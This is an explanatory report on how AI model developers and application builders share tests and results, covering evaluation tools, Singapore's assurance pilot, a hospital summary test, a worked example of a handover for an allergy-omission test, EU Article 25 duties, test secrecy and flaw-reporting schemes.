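The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is free software for writing and running AI tests, with more than 200 tests ready to use. Each test has three main parts: a dataset of test cases, a solver that produces answers, and a scorer that grades them. A test case is usually an input with the right answer or grading guidance. The solver can be anything from a single prompt to a full agent, so a builder can keep a developer's dataset and use its own product as the solver. Inspect can run agents written outside it and isolate any code they produce, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use it, according to hamel.dev's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, so a developer could send a twelve-person company the same test files that its own staff run.

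Project Moonshot, from Singapore, requires less work from the user. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, a builder enters the access key for its application, picks a test, names a second model to act as judge, chooses the number of prompts and clicks "Run". Moonshot then gives the application a grade from A to E. The example in the instructions tests whether an application discloses private data. An A on that test would not show that the hospital's tool keeps one patient's history out of another patient's notes, because a ready-made test is written without knowledge of the records the tool can access.

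Singapore's own guidance supports this. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from the government agency that owns the AI Verify Foundation, covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to malicious prompts. A builder first tests the whole application, then its components if the results are disappointing. IMDA recommends no public benchmark for biased decisions or data leakage, because too much depends on the application. Its accuracy benchmarks cover general facts about Singapore and its neighbours, and Singapore's law, so they would not help with medical notes.

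Public tests are more useful for checking for undesirable content, because many products should refuse the same things. IMDA recommends AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, for content that is harmful or illegal in a Western context. It is developing separate tests for Singapore and Southeast Asia. The maker of a talking bear could use AILuminate as a first check, but would need a much stricter test for conversations with four-year-olds.

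NIST AI 800-2, the January 2026 US draft on automated benchmarks, provides guidance rather than software for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Its main value for sharing is in the guidance on reporting. If a customer complains that a model "scored 82%", the developer can try to reproduce the result if the customer also reports the model version, prompt, tools and number of attempts, but can do little with the score alone.

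### What happened when companies tested real applications

Singapore has also tried application testing on a modest scale. In its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, 16 specialist firms tested applications from 17 organisations, including banks, hospitals and an airport. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) calls all 17 organisations "deployers", though five were building products for other companies to use. Fifteen of the applications summarised text, 13 looked up documents before answering, and only three used a model to direct an agent's work. Sixteen were live, seven of them only in beta or with a limited group of users.

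Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to look for harmful content in public-facing applications. They wrote their own questions, adapted old records, or had models generate unusual test cases. In five cases the testers faced confidentiality or security restrictions, and in four they could not see enough of what happened inside the application. Most tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, which even a small builder could probably manage.

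Grading was also hard to automate. Most testers used both human reviewers and a language model as judge. (The foundation's text gives 14 cases with model judges and 13 with human reviewers, while its table has these figures reversed.) The model judges needed careful instructions, and experts had to check them. Even a standard measure such as "faithfulness" can mean either that the source supports everything in the answer or only that nothing in the answer contradicts the source. A medical note that omits a penicillin allergy can pass both tests, because they check only what the note contains.

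Most testers ran only a few hundred cases, too few to find rare failures. A guest article in the foundation's report, by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, puts the number of prompts needed to catch a 1-in-10,000 failure with 99.99% confidence at about 10,000. That is far too low. The number of independent trials needed is

n = ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,000

With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is about 63%. A builder that reused the method would repeat the mistake.

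The pilot is good evidence about how companies test applications, but not about how well the applications worked, because the organisers chose not to see the results. The testing firms also had a commercial interest in the conclusion that applications need specialist testing. None of the large model developers was among the named participants, so the pilot did not try out passing tests and results between developers and builders.

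Its successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That month Singapore announced a scheme to accredit outside testers. This could help small builders, which have trouble judging the quality of testing firms.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute, SGAISI, has since published more detailed advice, written after evaluators from several countries discussed what makes a good test. It suggests starting with a small set of realistic cases, varying their details to create more, and having experts compare the results with real use. It also suggests using fixed rules to grade whatever is objective and model judges for the rest. The institute describes one problem as unsolved: results depend so heavily on context that evaluators struggle to compare one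 deployment with another. A developer that received test results from 400 medical companies therefore could not simply average them.

### Handing a test to the maker of the hospital's tool

Changi General Hospital in Singapore had to replace a popular open-source measure of summary quality that it had been trying out on its own AI tool. The hospital built the tool on a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's Claude to summarise reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples and recommend when each patient should return. Such quality measures may give every fact in a summary equal weight, even though one wrong number of polyps can make the summary useless.

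The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes a more specific test, written by the consulting firm SoftServe. Experts recorded the correct answers for about 100 anonymised reports. SoftServe checked eight facts in each summary separately against those answers, and turned the medical guidelines into code that could check the recommendation. The tool sometimes made the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, which a test of the recommendation alone would have missed. The work took about 30 hours. A hundred reports is still a very small sample, because by the rule of three even a perfect result would be consistent with a failure rate of 3%.

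The maker of the note-taking tool in the running example could start further ahead if the model's developer gave it a test to adapt. Suppose the developer has a set of 500 invented consultations, each of which mentions an allergy. It also sends its scorer, advice to let the model reason before it writes, and a warning that the model sometimes drops details that patients mention in passing. The toolmaker then replaces most of the test:

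| Part of the test | What the developer supplies | What the toolmaker uses instead |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model with a plain prompt | The whole product, from microphone to finished note |
| Data | 500 invented transcripts | Recordings with local accents, drug names and background noise |
| Grader | A model that checks whether the transcript supports the note | A rule that every allergy must appear in the note, with doctors checking doubtful cases |
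| Pass mark | The previous model's score | No missed severe allergies, and otherwise at least as good as doctors' own notes |

The developer's 500 transcripts are still useful as a first check and as examples of what to record. The hospital should help set the pass mark, since its patients bear the risk. The rest of the handover might go as follows, again with invented figures.

1. The toolmaker tests the graders before it tests the product. Doctors take 40 good notes and delete an allergy from each. The developer's grader flags 2 of them, because it looks for unsupported statements and these notes contain hardly any. The new rule flags 38, or 95%.

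2. It runs 3,000 recorded consultations through the product. The new rule flags 19 notes, and doctors confirm that all 19 omit an allergy. Since the rule catches about 95% of omissions, the true number is probably about 19 / 0.95 = 20, or 1 in 150. The product fails.

3. It looks for the cause by changing one part at a time and running each failed case repeatedly, since some failures come and go by chance. In 13 cases, the allergy reappears once the toolmaker removes the 150-word limit. In 4, the speech recogniser never wrote the allergy down. In the last 2, the transcript is correct and the limit is gone, but the model still drops the allergy.

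4. The toolmaker repairs the word limit itself. It reports the four transcription failures to the speech recogniser's developer and the other two to the language model's developer. Each report gives the model version and settings, how often the failure recurs, and a version of the consultation with an invented patient. The real recordings stay with the toolmaker.

5. The language model's developer writes more cases like those two, adds them to its own tests, and warns other medical customers. The toolmaker tests its repaired product on recordings it has not used before, because it might otherwise have fixed only the 19 cases it knew about.

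The third step makes the exchange useful to the developer. If the toolmaker had reported all 19 omissions, the developer would have spent most of its time on mistakes in somebody else's product. With hundreds of customers, it would soon have stopped reading the reports.

### What European law makes them share

European law requires less sharing than this. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum that developers must tell system builders in their documentation: the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, its architecture and size, its licence, the formats it accepts, and the type and source of the data used to train and test it. The list does not include test results. The law also requires the documentation to give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. That would be hard without any results, but the developer largely decides how to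 meet this requirement.

Article 25(4) sets a stronger duty for high-risk systems. The system's provider and any company that supplies a part of it must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give, so that the provider can comply with the law. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, now lists AI models among those parts. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. These rules apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. If the hospital's tool is not high-risk, its maker will have no right to such an agreement.

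The Code of Practice encourages sharing but stops short of requiring it. In recital (e) of the safety chapter published by the European Commission, signatories recognise that sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure has advantages and that cooperating with system builders is important. A recital explains the purpose of a commitment but is not itself a commitment. The chapter, including this recital, also does not cover faults such as missing allergies.

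*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines what Article 25(4) leaves unclear. Schnurr wrote it in June, before the amendments, for the think tank CERRE, again with support or input from Microsoft and other companies. His first concern is that the article does not specify what suppliers must share, so suppliers who fear open-ended demands may refuse to supply medical companies at all. He suggests what they could provide for each legal duty. For accuracy, that might include the model's average performance, how much performance varies between contexts, what makes it worse, how the supplier tested the model, and any known faults. Such a list would fill much of the gap in Annex XII.

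The companies also may not know each other. The toolmaker might rent its model through a cloud company and have no contract with the developer. An agent might call an outside search service whose operator doesn't know it is helping to sort job applications. Schnurr therefore recommends passing information along existing contracts, from the developer to the cloud company and then to the toolmaker. He would impose the duty only on suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system.

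Chains of contracts are practical, but under the two recommendations together, the cloud company would owe the toolmaker information that only the developer has, while the developer would owe the toolmaker nothing. Schnurr acknowledges that the article largely leaves out these earlier links and asks for guidance on them. Without it, the cloud company would have to negotiate for the information itself, and a small reseller might fail to get it. The narrower duty would also suit large suppliers, including some of the companies that supported the paper.

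Schnurr would let suppliers refuse requests unrelated to a specific legal duty, and would allow broader requests for components that have more effect on the system's risks. A supplier could also rule out high-risk uses in its terms, but those terms would not protect it if it had marketed the component for such uses or knowingly accepted them in its contract. That seems right, since hospitals used Whisper despite OpenAI's warning against high-risk uses.

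The July amendments addressed some of these complaints, but in the wrong part of the law. Under Article 25(2), when someone turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, the original company must now, where relevant, disclose known limitations and failure modes and give targeted access for testing. The toolmaker needs the same information and access from the model's developer, but these duties do not extend to ordinary suppliers under Article 25(4). The AI Office could include them in the template contract terms that the law allows it to publish, although companies would not have to use those terms.

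### Keeping tests secret and still sharing them

A test that everyone can download may stop working, because developers train models on text from the internet and the questions may be in it. If a model has memorised a share l of the answers and gets a share a of the others right, its score will be

score = l + (1 − l) × a

A model that answers 70% of unseen drug questions correctly, but has memorised 30% of the test, will score 79%. A builder can detect this by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the two scores. The builder can also avoid the problem by testing on recordings from its own hospital, which have never been online.

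Test publishers can keep some questions secret. MLCommons uses hidden prompts for AILuminate's official grades and separate prompts for practice, while the security firm Lakera supplies its benchmark of malicious prompts only on request. But a builder cannot read hidden questions to check whether they suit its product, and questions can still leak when someone sends them to a model that the developer hosts. Signatories of the European code promise not to train on outside evaluators' test runs without permission, and builders could ask for the same promise in their contracts.

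Some tests are too dangerous to publish. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen would give some help to someone trying to make one. Few builders need to run such a test. The maker of an AI laboratory assistant needs to know that the model has a dangerous ability and which safeguards to keep on, and the developer can tell it both without revealing the test questions. The developer can also supply the safeguards. Measure 5.1 of the code lists "offering tools for other actors to use" among its examples of ways to reduce systemic risk, and a filter for dangerous biology requests would be one such tool. The developer can share the full tests with government institutes and vetted evaluators.

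Developers and builders may both withhold information to protect commercial secrets. A developer may not want customers to see where its model does worse than a rival's, and a builder may not want to describe its product to a developer that could copy it. Schnurr proposes choosing how to share information according to its sensitivity. A developer would publish general facts about its model, share test results with individual customers under a confidentiality agreement, and show its most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party, which would check it. He points out that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for the last option, since the supplier owes the information to the system's provider. A third party could work under a contract, but sending the information to a regulator instead would need official guidance.

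An accredited testing firm could act as the third party for the hospital's tool. It would see the developer's detailed results and the toolmaker's prompt, and tell each company only what that company needed to fix. This would cost more than having the companies email each other, and both would have to trust the firm.

### When the model changes

Shared results also go out of date. Schnurr distinguishes information a supplier sends without being asked from information a customer requests. Notice of updates belongs in the first group, because a toolmaker cannot ask about a change it has not noticed, while information about an unexplained failure belongs in the second. A contract could require the developer to announce changes some weeks ahead and keep the old version running in the meantime.

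The toolmaker would use that time to rerun its tests. At the earlier estimate of about $550 in fees for 300 trials, testing six updates a year would cost about $3,300. Running the same 300 cases on both versions would show which ones had started to fail. If the grader is also a hosted model, the toolmaker needs to watch for changes to it too, because a stricter grader could lower the scores even if the product had not become worse.

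A toolmaker that downloads a model's weights can keep the same version indefinitely, so its earlier test results remain valid for that model. But it may never hear about a fault that the developer discovers later, because the developer does not know who has a copy.

### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

A fault often affects more companies than the one that finds it. Several makers of talking toys had the same trouble with long conversations, and several speech recognisers produced text during silence. If each builder reports only to its own supplier, other builders have to find the fault themselves.

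In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, modelled on how security researchers report faults in software. People who find a flaw would report it on a standard form and follow agreed rules for responsible testing. Developers would run programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and would promise not to take legal action against people who followed the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect.

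The proposal is mainly for outside researchers, but it would suit system builders too. The toolmaker could report the two missing allergies to the centre on the standard form, and the centre could ask other developers to test their own models on the same invented consultations. This would not work for every report. Some flaws depend on product details that the builder will not reveal, and if the centre published a dangerous flaw too early, it would help attackers.

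The European code already has part of such a system. Signatories must have a public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, and they cannot normally delay an outside evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days. The limit on delays covers independent evaluators who follow the code's conditions, and it is unclear whether a paying customer would count as one. A builder that depends on a single developer may well prefer to keep quiet about problems it finds.

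Lawyers may also advise both sides to keep quiet. A developer that receives a report about missing allergies can no longer claim it did not know, and a toolmaker that receives a list of known failures has less excuse for ignoring them. The code's signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that would not stop a patient's lawyer from using the report in court. A legal duty to report would help, because staying silent would then be risky too.

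Similar reports have led to changes in medicine. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, describe how an American database of vaccine side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17. Reports of racial disparities in how medical devices failed led to new guidance on whom to include in tests before sale. Weidinger and colleagues want AI developers to learn from use in the same way. For example, if monitoring showed that people often misunderstood and misapplied model-written code, developers could start testing whether the code was easy to read as well as whether it ran.

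Schnurr suggests that companies could set up a shared database of AI incidents, as in aviation and cybersecurity, with a standard form and protection for trade secrets. A toolmaker could use it to report a fault during a trial, while doctors were still checking every note, long before the fault appeared in the public AI Incident Database.
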